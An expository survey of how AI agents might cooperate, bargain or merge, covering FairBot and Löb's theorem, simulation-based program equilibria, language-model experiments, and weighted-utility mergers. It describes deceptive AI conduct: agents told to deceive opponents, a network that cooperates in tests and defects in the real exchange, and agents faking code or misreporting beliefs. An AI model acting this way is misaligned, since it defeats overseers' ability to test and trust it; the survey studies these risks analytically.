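In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues studied a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use the standard axioms of arithmetic, which can describe programs because one can encode any program as a number.

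FairBot never cooperates with a defector, provided that the axioms prove only true statements. It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require an endless series of proofs about each other's proofs. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and about 95% guessed that the programs would defect.

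In fact they cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. A formal system can prove the statement "if P has a proof, then P is true" only for claims P that it can also prove outright. So to show that P has a proof, it is enough to prove that a proof of P would make P true.

Let P be the claim that both FairBots cooperate.

1. Suppose P has a proof. Each FairBot then finds a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates, and P is true.
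2. Step 1 relies only on how the two programs work, so the formal system can carry out the same reasoning. It can therefore prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
4. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

Critch and colleagues outline why Löb's theorem works here. Let S be the sentence "If this sentence has a proof, then both programs cooperate." Suppose S has a proof. A machine can check that proof, so there is also a proof that S has a proof. Together, the two give a proof that both programs cooperate, and once the programs find it, they do. We have now shown that if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. That statement is S itself, so we have proved S, and both programs cooperate. The proof avoids the regress because S refers to itself directly.

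A real program can't search forever, so Critch and colleagues studied DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a FairBot that stops after checking every possible proof up to a certain length. Ten characters are too few to prove even that a program which always defects will defect, but a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, are plenty. Two DUPOCs cooperate if the limit is high enough. Checking every string of characters would take impractically long, but if both programs first check the proof that two DUPOCs cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second.

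FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and with some that use different axioms. But it cooperates with programs that would cooperate no matter what, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. They designed a variant, PrudentBot, that defects against such programs and still cooperates with FairBot and itself. All these programs need an opponent they can analyze, so if Blue's program would cooperate but its code is too complicated for Red's program to prove it, Red's program defects.

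The outcome depends on the default action. Critch and colleagues also studied a program called CUPOD, which cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD sounds friendlier than DUPOC. The argument is the same as before with the actions swapped. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues suggest that the same could happen to institutions. If two institutions cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal, becoming more transparent to each other could end the cooperation.

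Critch and colleagues could not determine what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. In November 2026, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues settled the question with a symmetry argument in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. In their formal system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DUPOC into CUPOD, so the two programs' proof searches succeed or fail together, and the programs take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CUPOD cooperates.

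Duclaux and colleagues wrote this proof, along with the proof that two DUPOCs cooperate, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The project has about 159,000 lines, most written by AI models. It also refuted one of Critch and colleagues' examples and resolved some of their other open questions.

Proof-based cooperation still leaves Red and Blue to bargain over terms. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, but many games have several, and each player prefers a different one. Barasz and colleagues note that using programs like FairBot turns such a game into a bargaining problem but doesn't show how to solve it.

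### Running the other program

If Blue's program is too complicated for proofs, Red's program can run it to find out what it does. But if Blue's program does the same, Red runs Blue running Red running Blue, and neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with some small probability, and otherwise runs the opponent and copies what the opponent does.

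Suppose the probability is 5%. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations is about 20 programs long on average. The last program in the chain cooperates without running a simulation, the one simulating it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both players cooperate every time. Against a program that always defects, such a program cooperates only 5% of the time. With the payoffs above, the defector earns 1.2 on average, less than it would earn by cooperating. Oesterheld compares the method to *tit for tat*, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

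The method fails with three players because each simulation starts two more, so the number keeps doubling. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which fixes the number of layers of simulation in advance. The shared list also lets the programs randomize jointly, whereas Tennenholtz's programs can only randomize separately. Red and Blue need joint lotteries for the geometric argument that an efficient deal maximizes a weighted sum. The paper also proves that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot support every result that Tennenholtz's exact-copy programs can.

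Researchers differ on whether proof or simulation is more practical. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), advocates of simulation consider it more robust than proof and "less mind-bending". Critch and colleagues reply that a well-directed search for proofs can be faster than mutual simulation.

### Language models as readers

Programmers have struggled to use these ideas in open competition. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs of any kind received each other's code. The top three finishers did not use the code and played at random. Language models offer another approach, since they can read a program and predict what it will do without a proof.

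Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models predict a program's behavior from its code. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and had models read each one and predict whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They then ran the programs to check the predictions. To rule out that the models were just recognizing well-known strategies by name, they also tested the models on masked code, with comments and class names removed, and on obfuscated code, with every name replaced by a meaningless string.

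| Model, reasoning step by step | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Obfuscation lowered the better models' scores by only a few points, so they must have been following the code's logic. Even so, o4-mini misjudged about 30 of the 239 programs in their original form. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better. This error rate may be tolerable in a game with many rounds, but it would be alarming for an agent deciding whether to give up everything it controls.

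In a second experiment, agents built on Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At every stage, each agent wrote a program that played ten rounds. From the second stage on, the agents could first read their opponent's previous program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents just to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it would help.

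All three kinds of agent generally did best when paired with honest agents. The deceptive agents and those told only to maximize their payoff exploited the honest ones, but only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The researchers also simulated a population in which agents with higher payoffs become more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could end up all honest or all deceptive. In a harder game, where players collect colored coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong color, the payoff-maximizing agents took over completely.

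The experiment is limited evidence for program equilibrium. The agents' programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved toward variants of tit for tat, which works without access to code.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) independently had language models revise their programs in response to an opponent's code. The method worked in several small coordination games and in a foraging task on a grid. However, players in coordination games mostly want the same thing, so they are less tempted to cheat than in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

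Glass's own study, from August 2026, does away with code. Each strategy is a short document in ordinary language. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the other player or keeps them all. A language model reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Glass ran all 81 pairings of nine strategies, including each strategy with itself. Five of the nine show the pattern:

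| Strategy | When it shares | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the other would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | With cooperators, unless they are too generous to others | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | If the other would share with someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.4 |

Selfish came last because almost no other program shared with it. Sharing also lowers a program's score only slightly, because Glass's scoring counts each extra unit for less than the one before. Receiving one share makes up for giving about five. Glass reports that conditional strategies still do well over a wide range of payoffs.

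Two Mirrors face the same circular problem as two FairBots. Each shares if the other would, so both sharing and both refusing are consistent. Two FairBots resolve this by proof, but the Mirrors share only because the language model interprets them that way. Two other models, given the same documents, made the same decision in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases.

Conditional cooperators can also fail to cooperate with one another. Cooperation coalition refuses to share with Generous because Generous rewards selfish players. Chivalry punishes anyone who takes from Generous, so Chivalry and Cooperation coalition take from each other. When Glass simulated populations with strong selection, Chivalry and Generous nearly died out for about 80% of starting points and survived for the rest. Red and Blue could have a similar conflict if both reward cooperation but disagree about what counts as cooperating.

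### When programs see only part of each other

Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that get only clues about their opponent. They used eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. The clues give each program a probability for each of the eight opponents. A program with a *caution* of 0.8 cooperates only if there is at least an 80% chance that the opponent is one it would cooperate with. *Transparency* measures how much the clues reveal, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (exactly which program the opponent is).

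At full transparency, mutual defection was still an equilibrium. But when the researchers simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs spread, every population ended up fully cooperative. This result assumes one answer to an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be, which affects two of the pairings. Under the opposite assumption, about 96% of populations reached full cooperation.

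At lower transparency, cooperation appeared suddenly. With a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population cooperated fully at 0.48. More cautious programs needed more transparency, and those with a caution of 1 needed full transparency. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 if the clues came from the programs' behavior and 0.07 if the clues came from their code. If the proof-length problem goes the other way, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold.

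These numbers don't carry over to other settings. A transparency of 0.48 means the clues remove 48% of the uncertainty about which of eight known programs the opponent is, but a real AI opponent would not come from a list of eight known programs.

A more general theorem in the same paper covers games where each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes a different action. If players don't choose their programs at random, the equilibria of these games have the same outcomes as the ordinary game without code-reading, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Red can learn a great deal about Blue and still be unable to trust it, if Blue can change its action without changing anything Red sees.

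### From short programs to neural networks

FairBot can be written in a few lines of code, but today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose behavior depends on billions of numbers set during training. Lin and colleagues point out that feeding one network's numbers into another would take too much computation to be practical. It is also unclear how the second network should interpret them, since very different sets of numbers can produce the same behavior. Cooper and colleagues write that proving anything about a large network's output may be difficult or impossible.

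Duclaux and colleagues call the gap between toy programs and large networks a major piece of unfinished work. They expect mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network, to help, because it might identify the features that let other agents predict what the network will do. None of the experiments described here tried to read a network's goals from its internals. Red would need something like that before a merger, because it would have to know what the merged agent will pursue for the rest of time, not just its next move.

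Red could instead test Blue's network by running it in many situations. But if the network can tell the tests from the real exchange, it can cooperate in every test and then defect in the real exchange. Duclaux and colleagues give this as an example of a change in behavior that the opponent can't detect.

Blue could also write and submit a short, readable program, as the Kimi K2 agents did. Red would then need to be sure that this program controls Blue's resources. Tennenholtz assumes a computer that runs whatever the players submit, and Barasz and colleagues admit that their perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial. One proposed solution is *secure joint construction*, in which the parties build their successor together and check it before handing anything over.

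Even if agents could inspect each other perfectly, cooperating would not merge them. Two FairBots can cooperate when one player wants paperclips and the other wants thumbtacks. Neither program contains a combined utility function, and each player keeps its own goals after the game. Red and Blue could define cooperation as handing all their resources to a merged agent, with each doing so only if it can prove that the other will. They would still have to agree on the weights, and they could not tell from the proof whether one of them had lied about its preferences to get better weights. If they can enforce any single deal by reading each other's programs, they also have less reason to merge.

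## 2008 to 2018: the proposal that AIs would merge instead of trading

Two AIs that could enforce any single deal might still prefer to merge, because a long future would require many deals. Dai made this argument in 2008 by comparing AIs to companies. Over the next ten years, other writers added a way to carry out a merger and a rule for weighting each AI's utility function, though the rule is the weaker part of the proposal.

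### Why AIs might merge when companies would not

Two companies that could gain by cooperating can either trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain over each contract and enforce it, and they miss some good deals because each hides information from the other. Suppose a supplier can make a part for $80 and a buyer would pay up to $100. If the supplier wrongly believes the buyer would pay $110 and holds out for that price, there is no sale.

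Merging avoids some of these costs but increases *agency costs*, which arise when people act on behalf of others whose interests they don't fully share. The managers of a merged company may care more about their own pay and status than about its owners, so the owners have to keep monitoring them and offering them incentives for as long as the company exists.

Dai argued that AIs could merge without these lasting costs. Two AIs would build a third that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The new AI would have no separate interests, so each original AI would need to check it only once, during construction.

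| | Costs of trading | Costs of merging |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Bargaining, enforcement and hidden information, deal after deal | Agency costs for as long as the company exists |
| AIs | The same | One bargain over the weights and one check of the new agent |

This is why Dai thought that a whole society of AIs might merge into one. The AIs would still have to bargain, but they would replace many small negotiations with one over everything they will ever have. Dai later accepted this point, explaining that the aim was to eliminate courts, not bargaining.

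The comparison with companies also leaves out the fact that owners who keep monitoring their managers can replace them if something goes wrong. If two AIs check their successor once and then shut down, they can't correct a mistake that appears later.

Dai's argument treats each AI as an optimizer, though Dai had previously argued against equating intelligence with optimization. An AI might, for example, want answers to philosophical questions before it decides what to maximize. Dai suggested that once an AI has dealt with any such goals, we can view its remaining work as optimization. If so, some AIs might not be ready to merge until late in their development.

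### Why the process might stop early

Some minds may be unable to merge into a new machine but able to rewrite their own goals. Dai proposed that a group of them could all adopt the same combined utility function, which would work just as well as merging if they could verify and enforce the agreement, perhaps through a trusted third party. Groups could keep combining until only two blocs remained, with no third party left to trust.

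The process could also stop before that. If three blocs remain, the third has little reason to help the other two merge into a larger rival.

Mergers of three or more agents face another problem even if every agent can verify the others. *Freaky unfairness*, a LessWrong post, describes "nasty games", in which no division gives every coalition at least what it could secure by itself. Suppose Red, Blue and a third AI, Green, compete for 100 units of a resource, and any two of them can take all of it. If they agree to split it equally, Red and Blue can do better by excluding Green and taking 50 each. Green can then offer Blue 60 to change sides, which leaves Red looking for a new partner. Whatever split the three agree on, some pair can gain by abandoning it. The result may depend on which two AIs merge first, since they can then dictate terms to the third.

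### Secure joint construction

Blue can send Red a copy of its source code, but the copy doesn't prove what Blue's machine is actually running. Tim Freeman proposed a way around this, which Dai named *secure joint construction*:

1. Blue shows Red the code that it wants to prove it runs.
2. Red and Blue build a new machine together, and both watch to make sure that it runs this code.
3. Blue transfers all its resources to the new machine and shuts down.

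Red then knows which code controls Blue's former resources. Dai pointed out that a small change turns this procedure into a merger. Red and Blue bargain over the code for a joint successor, build it together, and then both transfer their resources to it and shut down.

Proving what a new machine runs should be easier than proving what an existing AI runs. To check Blue as it is, Red would have to search all of Blue's hardware for anything Blue had hidden there, perhaps years earlier. With a new machine, Red and Blue can choose a design that is easy to inspect and watch every step of its assembly.

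Secure joint construction also requires both AIs to take part, which limits one kind of bullying because Red can't force a proof on Blue. If Red could prove its code to Blue without Blue's consent, it could rewrite itself to reject any deal that gave it less than 90 of 100 units, prove that it had done so, and leave Blue to choose between 10 units and nothing.

The transfer is the riskiest step, because one AI might hand over its resources while the other keeps its own. Dai's solution was to have the new agent carry out the agreement only if both AIs transfer their resources. If only one does, the new agent acts exactly as that AI would have acted.

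We can apply this to the disarmament problem, in which Red and Blue each get 3 if both disarm but only 1 if both cheat. With the fallback, their choices look like this, with Red's payoff first:

| | Blue transfers | Blue holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Red transfers | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Red holds back | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Originally, an AI could get a payoff of 5 by cheating while the other disarmed. It no longer can, so neither AI gains by holding back or loses by transferring first.

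Dai conjectured that agents can enforce the same deals by merging as by reading each other's code. For two players, merging can support any deal that Tennenholtz's programs can. Merging also makes a joint lottery easier, since a single machine can toss the coin for both parties.

The fallback works only if each AI can tell that the other has handed over *everything*. Blue might keep a hidden weapon or leave behind other agents loyal to it. Red would need to know about these as well as about the new machine.

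Another difficulty is that you can know a machine's code without knowing what the machine will do. *Self-modification as a game theory problem* (2017), another LessWrong post, compares this to the problem an AI faces when it builds an improved version of itself. The AI wants to prove that its successor will pursue the same goal. But the successor will act on its own proofs, so the AI needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system can't prove this even about itself. An AI that insists on this guarantee can only build successors that reason in weaker systems than its own.

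According to the post, a good theory of cooperation between AIs would also explain how one AI can modify itself safely, so neither problem can be much easier than the other. If this is right, Dai's single check would be hard to carry out, though AIs that became powerful by rewriting themselves may already have solved the problem. One commenter noted that an AI can test its successor in a simulated world before releasing it. Two merging AIs could do the same, but they would get evidence rather than proof.

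### Would merging replace arms races?

In the comments on *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, one participant argued that any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war, because each could fake its source code and so neither would ever have good reason to trust the other. An advocate of merging replied that sufficiently rational agents would agree on the likely outcome of a war and divide their resources accordingly. The advocate said that even a benevolent AI and a paperclip maximizer would merge immediately. If a war would destroy some amount of resources, the advocate reasoned, the benevolent AI would be better off merging and spending half that amount on paperclips.

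The skeptic answered that the paperclip AI would then arm itself to get a better deal, and that the resulting arms race could turn into a real war. The advocate thought the AIs would account for the predicted arms race when they bargained, so they would not need to build anything.

This works only if the AIs agree about what each *could* have built. If Red gives Blue credit only for weapons that Red can see, Blue still has a reason to build some before they negotiate. The prospect of a merger could even encourage an arms race, because the terms will last forever.

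Another commenter cited the political scientist James Fearon, who concluded that rationally led states would fight instead of making a deal for essentially two reasons. They may have private information, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the deal. Secure joint construction addresses the commitment problem, but an AI that might have to fight still has good reason to exaggerate its strength or keep its plans secret.

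Suppose Red and Blue are competing for 100 units, and a war would destroy 20 of them and give the winner the rest. Red has a 50% chance of winning, or 80% if it has a secret weapon. Blue thinks there is a 10% chance that Red has the weapon.

| | Red expects from war | Blue expects from war |
|---|---|---|
| Red has no weapon | 40 | 40 |
| Red has the weapon | 64 | 16 |
| Blue's estimate | | 37.6 |

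If Red has the weapon, it will not accept less than 64 units, which leaves at most 36 for Blue. Blue expects 37.6 from a war, so it refuses any such split. Red can say that it has the weapon, but it would say the same if it were bluffing. They fight, although a 70/30 split would have been better for both.

Red could reveal the weapon, but then Blue might find a defense against it. The advocate suggested that Blue first commit to giving Red a larger share if an inspection confirms Red's claim. Blue could promise Red 70 units if the weapon exists and 50 if it doesn't. Red could then safely reveal the weapon, and both would do better than in a war.

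But Blue's promise has to be binding before the inspection. Blue could make it binding by letting Red watch it build a successor that contains the promise. A commenter objected that Blue would then have to reveal its secrets. Both sides would need to share everything with a neutral arbiter that already controlled all the relevant resources. The AIs would therefore have to create something like the merged agent before they could bargain over what it should want.

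Other objections were that merely mentioning a secret advantage gives some of it away, and that the secret might be a way of cheating on commitments. The weaker side might also drag out the talks while it gained strength.

The advocate also proposed another solution: the AIs could simulate the war, or fight it in 1% of the universe, and commit to accepting the result. But an accurate simulation would need details of both sides' weapons, and a small war would expose any weapons used in it. The commenter who cited Fearon suspected that agents without enough information to avoid a war may also be unwilling to commit to sharing that information. That commenter outlined a game that could test this, but nobody in the exchange solved it. The advocate admitted that bargaining between AIs is "a very hard problem and we know almost nothing about it".

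### The values handshake

In 2018 Alexander described a "values handshake" in which two AIs merge into one agent that weights their values according to "their strength (or chance of military victory, or whatever)". He suggests this rule loosely, without deriving it, in a speculative essay about God published on April Fools' Day.

There is a simple argument for using the chance of victory. Suppose the paperclip AI would win a war 60% of the time. If the two AIs instead hold a lottery with those odds, each keeps its chance of getting everything, and they avoid the destruction of war. Both therefore prefer the lottery. If each AI's utility is proportional to the resources it gets, a 60/40 split is worth as much to each of them as the lottery.

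This justifies the rule as an improvement on war, but not as the only reasonable deal. Suppose the AIs are competing for 100 units and a war would destroy a quarter of them:

| | Paperclip AI | Thumbtack AI |
|---|---|---|
| War, on average | 45 | 30 |
| Split by chance of victory | 60 | 40 |
| Nash's rule | 57.5 | 42.5 |

The AIs save 25 units by avoiding war. Alexander's rule gives 15 of these to the paperclip AI and 10 to the thumbtack AI, while Nash's rule divides them equally. The odds of winning don't determine which division to choose.

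The argument is also about shares of resources, not weights in a compromise objective. When each AI's utility equals its share, 60-40 weights leave the thumbtack AI with nothing, because the weighted sum is highest when the other AI gets everything. The thumbtack AI would therefore rather fight for its average of 30.

Dai's original proposal had a similar weakness. It averaged the parties' probabilities as well as their utility functions, which creates its own problems when their beliefs differ. Dai later turned to bargaining theory because a suitable bargaining solution gives each AI enough reason to merge.

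Using the chance of victory also ignores the damage that a loser can do. In Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), an AI called 9-tsiak has no hope of defeating an older and stronger rival. It could spend thousands of years building weapons that would make regions of space useless, to force its enemies to grant small concessions, but it decides to negotiate straight away instead.

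Suppose 9-tsiak would certainly lose a war over 100 units but could destroy 30 of them in the process. The victory rule would give it no weight. Nash's rule would give it 15 units and its rival 85, so each would get 15 more than it would from a war.

Alexander also considers giving weaker AIs more weight than their strength would justify. The argument relies on a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. God tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $5. If it lands tails, he gives you $1 million, but only if you would have paid after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just costs you $5. But if you were programming an AI before the toss, you would want it to pay, because that policy is worth almost $500,000 on average.

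A powerful AI might think of its own power as the result of a similar coin toss. It would then favor weaker AIs because they would have done the same for it if their positions had been reversed. This offers a possible reason for an AI that already knows it is strong to accept equal weights, which Harsanyi's impartial observer argument did not. Alexander suggests that if every AI reasoned this way, they would maximize the total utility of everyone willing to join the agreement.

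However, it is unclear what the coin toss is supposed to be. According to critical notes on Alexander's essay on the website Issawiki, some AIs may never have had a chance of being strong, perhaps because their values are too complicated. It isn't obvious whether such an AI should count equally. Counting every individual instead would reward those that make the most copies of themselves. Another doubt raised in the notes is whether everyone would join a single agreement, since two AIs might merge with each other and nobody else.

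### Compromise between agents who never meet

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) proposes a compromise for agents who can't verify or even contact one another, such as those in separate universes. It starts with a game in which 20 people each choose between keeping $5 and giving $2 to every other player. They get $38 each if they all give and $5 each if they all keep. If they all think alike, a player who decides to give has reason to expect the others to give too. Oesterheld argues that distant agents who reason alike should likewise all maximize the same weighted sum of their utility functions. If each agent favored its own values, it might choose 10 points for itself over 11 for another agent, and on average they would all be worse off. The weights should give everyone the same gain from the compromise, because with equal weights a millionaire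 might have to spend half her resources on a beggar's goals and get little in return. Oesterheld does not prove that such favoritism is always wasteful, and notes that in some cases no weights reliably benefit everyone. The argument assumes that the agents' decisions are correlated instead of requiring verification. Oesterheld expects it to matter little for interactions on Earth, where agents usually have better evidence about what others will do.

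## 2017: what happens to the weights when the parties hold different beliefs

Dai's original method for merging two AIs averaged their beliefs as well as their utility functions. Less than two months later, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, described a case in which this fails. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Trying a combination costs $1, which an AI could otherwise spend on something worth 2 points, and the contents of the safe are worth 3 points. Each AI is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. Alone, each would try its own combination, because it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points from doing so, which is more than 2. A merged agent with averaged beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance of being right. It would expect only 1.35 points from trying either one, so it would try neither. Both AIs foresee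 this and refuse to merge.

Critch and Russell (2017) showed in *Servant of Many Masters* that when the parties hold different beliefs, a merged agent must shift its weights over time toward whichever party's beliefs better predicted what the agent has seen, rather than keep them fixed. They had in mind people, companies or countries that share an AI system, but the mathematics is the same for two AIs that build a successor.

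### The cake bet

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what color the cake is, but they disagree about it. Alice thinks it is red with 90% probability and green with 10%, and Bob thinks the reverse. Both know all of this, and the robot will see the cake before dividing it.

An even split gives each of them 20. The robot could instead give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and so does Bob. This plan is in effect a bet on the color, with each of them staking half the cake. Both prefer it to the even split, although one of them will end up with nothing.

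A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this plan, because its scores for the options don't depend on the color. If Alice's weight is $r$ and Bob's is $1 - r$, giving Alice the whole cake scores $30r$, splitting it scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores $30(1 - r)$.

| Alice's fixed weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob everything | 0 | 30 |
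| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice everything | 30 | 0 |

At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie and the robot could break the tie by color, but either Alice or Bob would still expect at most 20.

Averaging the beliefs doesn't help. With equal weights, Dai's recipe produces a robot that gives red a 50% chance and maximizes the average of the two utilities. Under the bet, one person always gets 30 and the other 0, for an average of 15. The even split scores 20, so the robot splits the cake.

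### The theorem

Suppose the merged agent has observed $o_1, \dots, o_t$. Critch and Russell proved that on any Pareto-optimal plan, party $j$'s current weight is

$$w_j(t) \propto w_j \times P_j(o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

Here $w_j$ is the party's initial weight, and $P_j(o_1, \dots, o_t)$ is the probability that its original beliefs gave to those observations, given what the agent did. The agent then chooses the action that maximizes

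$$w_1(t)\,E_1[U_1] + w_2(t)\,E_2[U_2]$$

where $E_1[U_1]$ is the first party's expected utility according to its own beliefs, updated on everything the agent has seen, and $E_2[U_2]$ is the same for the second party.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Scaled to add up to 1, these are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27 and splitting it scores 20, so the robot honors the bet.

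The proof takes three steps:

1. Before the agent starts, each party judges a plan by its own beliefs. The parties can randomize between plans, so by the same geometric argument as for Harsanyi's theorem, a Pareto-optimal plan maximizes a fixed weighted sum of these initial expectations.
2. Each party's initial expectation is a sum over everything the agent might observe. Each possible observation adds the probability that the party gives it, times the party's expected utility if it happens.
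3. The best plan therefore makes each of these terms as large as possible separately. After a given observation, the agent multiplies each party's expected utility by its initial weight and by the probability the party gave to that observation.

If the parties have the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel out and the weights never change, which is Harsanyi's result. *Complete Class*, an online essay on the foundations of decision theory, derives a version of Critch and Russell's theorem in a different way.

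The theorem does not determine the initial weights, which the parties still have to bargain over. It also assumes that they know each other's beliefs, have taken them into account, and still disagree. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, calls this assumption critical and points out that it is unrealistic if Bob has seen things that Alice hasn't. Alice would then want to learn what Bob knows, and might give up some of her weight in exchange.

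### Still a single optimizer

Critch and Russell showed that an agent with shifting weights is equivalent to a single ordinary agent that doesn't know which of two worlds it is in. In Alice's world, everything works as Alice believes and only her utility counts, and likewise for Bob's. The initial weights are the probabilities of the two worlds. As the agent makes observations, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and they become the current weights. A plan is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some initial weights, it is the best plan for this mixture of the two parties' problems.

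The merged agent is therefore still an expected-utility maximizer with one objective. In the model, Bob has no way to block a decision after his weight has fallen.

Critch stresses that the two worlds are a fiction. They link facts to values in a way that neither party believes in, as if the color of the cake could reveal who deserves it. Critch suggests that a person who reasoned this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question by observing the world.

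### Better predictions bring more influence

Small disagreements about the facts can add up quickly. Suppose Red and Blue start with equal weights, and the merged agent makes ten observations, to each of which Red had assigned a probability of 0.6 and Blue 0.4. The last column shows how the agent would divide 100 units of a resource at that point if each party's utility were the square root of its share.

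| Observations so far | Weights (Red, Blue) | Division of 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50, 50 | 50 / 50 |
| 1 | 60, 40 | 69 / 31 |
| 3 | 77, 23 | 92 / 8 |
| 5 | 88, 12 | 98 / 2 |
| 10 | 98, 2 | 99.97 / 0.03 |

Blue's values had no effect on this result, which would be the same if Blue were the only party that cared about conscious experience and Red wanted paperclips. Parties keep influence by predicting accurately, so a merger that starts with many values in its objective may soon act on only one party's values. This is a problem for error-blunting, which relies on several value holders keeping some influence. A party that is wrong about the facts loses its ability to correct anyone else's mistakes about values.

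However, the illustration assumes that Blue never learns. If Blue had instead given a 10% chance to Red's whole view of the world being right, the weights after ten observations would be about 90 to 10. Blue's weight could never fall below 1/11, or about 9%, because Blue's beliefs would always give the observations at least a tenth of the probability that Red's did. If AIs share their evidence and take each other's views seriously, their weights may therefore move only a little. A party can also regain weight if later observations favor it, unless it gave zero probability to something that happened, in which case its weight stays at zero forever.

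### An experiment on a frozen lake

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* tested the theorem on a simulated agent that crosses a grid representing a frozen lake. Party 1 wants the agent to reach one square and believes every move succeeds. Party 2 wants the agent to reach a different square and believes each move has a 20% chance of sending it the wrong way.

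In a world where every move succeeded, the agent first headed for Party 2's square. After eight successful moves in a row, which had a probability of about 17% under Party 2's beliefs, it turned toward Party 1's. In a slippery world, the first move went wrong, which Party 1 had considered impossible, so Party 1's weight dropped to zero and the agent went to Party 2's square.

The researchers also estimated how much reward the losing party expected at each step. In the first run, Party 2 thought it had a good chance until the agent turned, and then its expectations fell sharply. The researchers worried that a party in this position would be tempted to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell likewise noted that such contracts work only if the parties will uphold them after the bets are settled. Two countries that share an AI might not do so, but two AIs that have handed over their resources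 and shut down can't back out, so their bets are easier to enforce.

### Lying about beliefs

Peer reviewers of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* disagreed about how practical the scheme is. One doubted that people would insist on a Pareto-optimal plan, since they often prefer a fairer deal. The same reviewer thought the parties might be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely. Another liked that a party does better by supplying an accurate model of the world, and thought this eliminated the problem of cheating.

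The rule gives parties an incentive to misreport their beliefs. In the cake example, suppose the initial weights are equal and Bob reports his beliefs honestly, but Alice claims to give red a 30% chance when she really gives it 90%. If the cake is red, her weight is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, which is still enough to win her the whole cake. If it is green, her weight is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.9), or about 0.44, so the robot splits the cake. By her real beliefs, Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. Bob expects 18, less than the 20 he would get from an even split. Critch lists this incentive among the problems that a satisfactory theory of negotiation has to solve. AIs that could inspect each other's beliefs would avoid it, but that is at least as hard as inspecting each other's goals.

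### Why beliefs and values can't be combined separately

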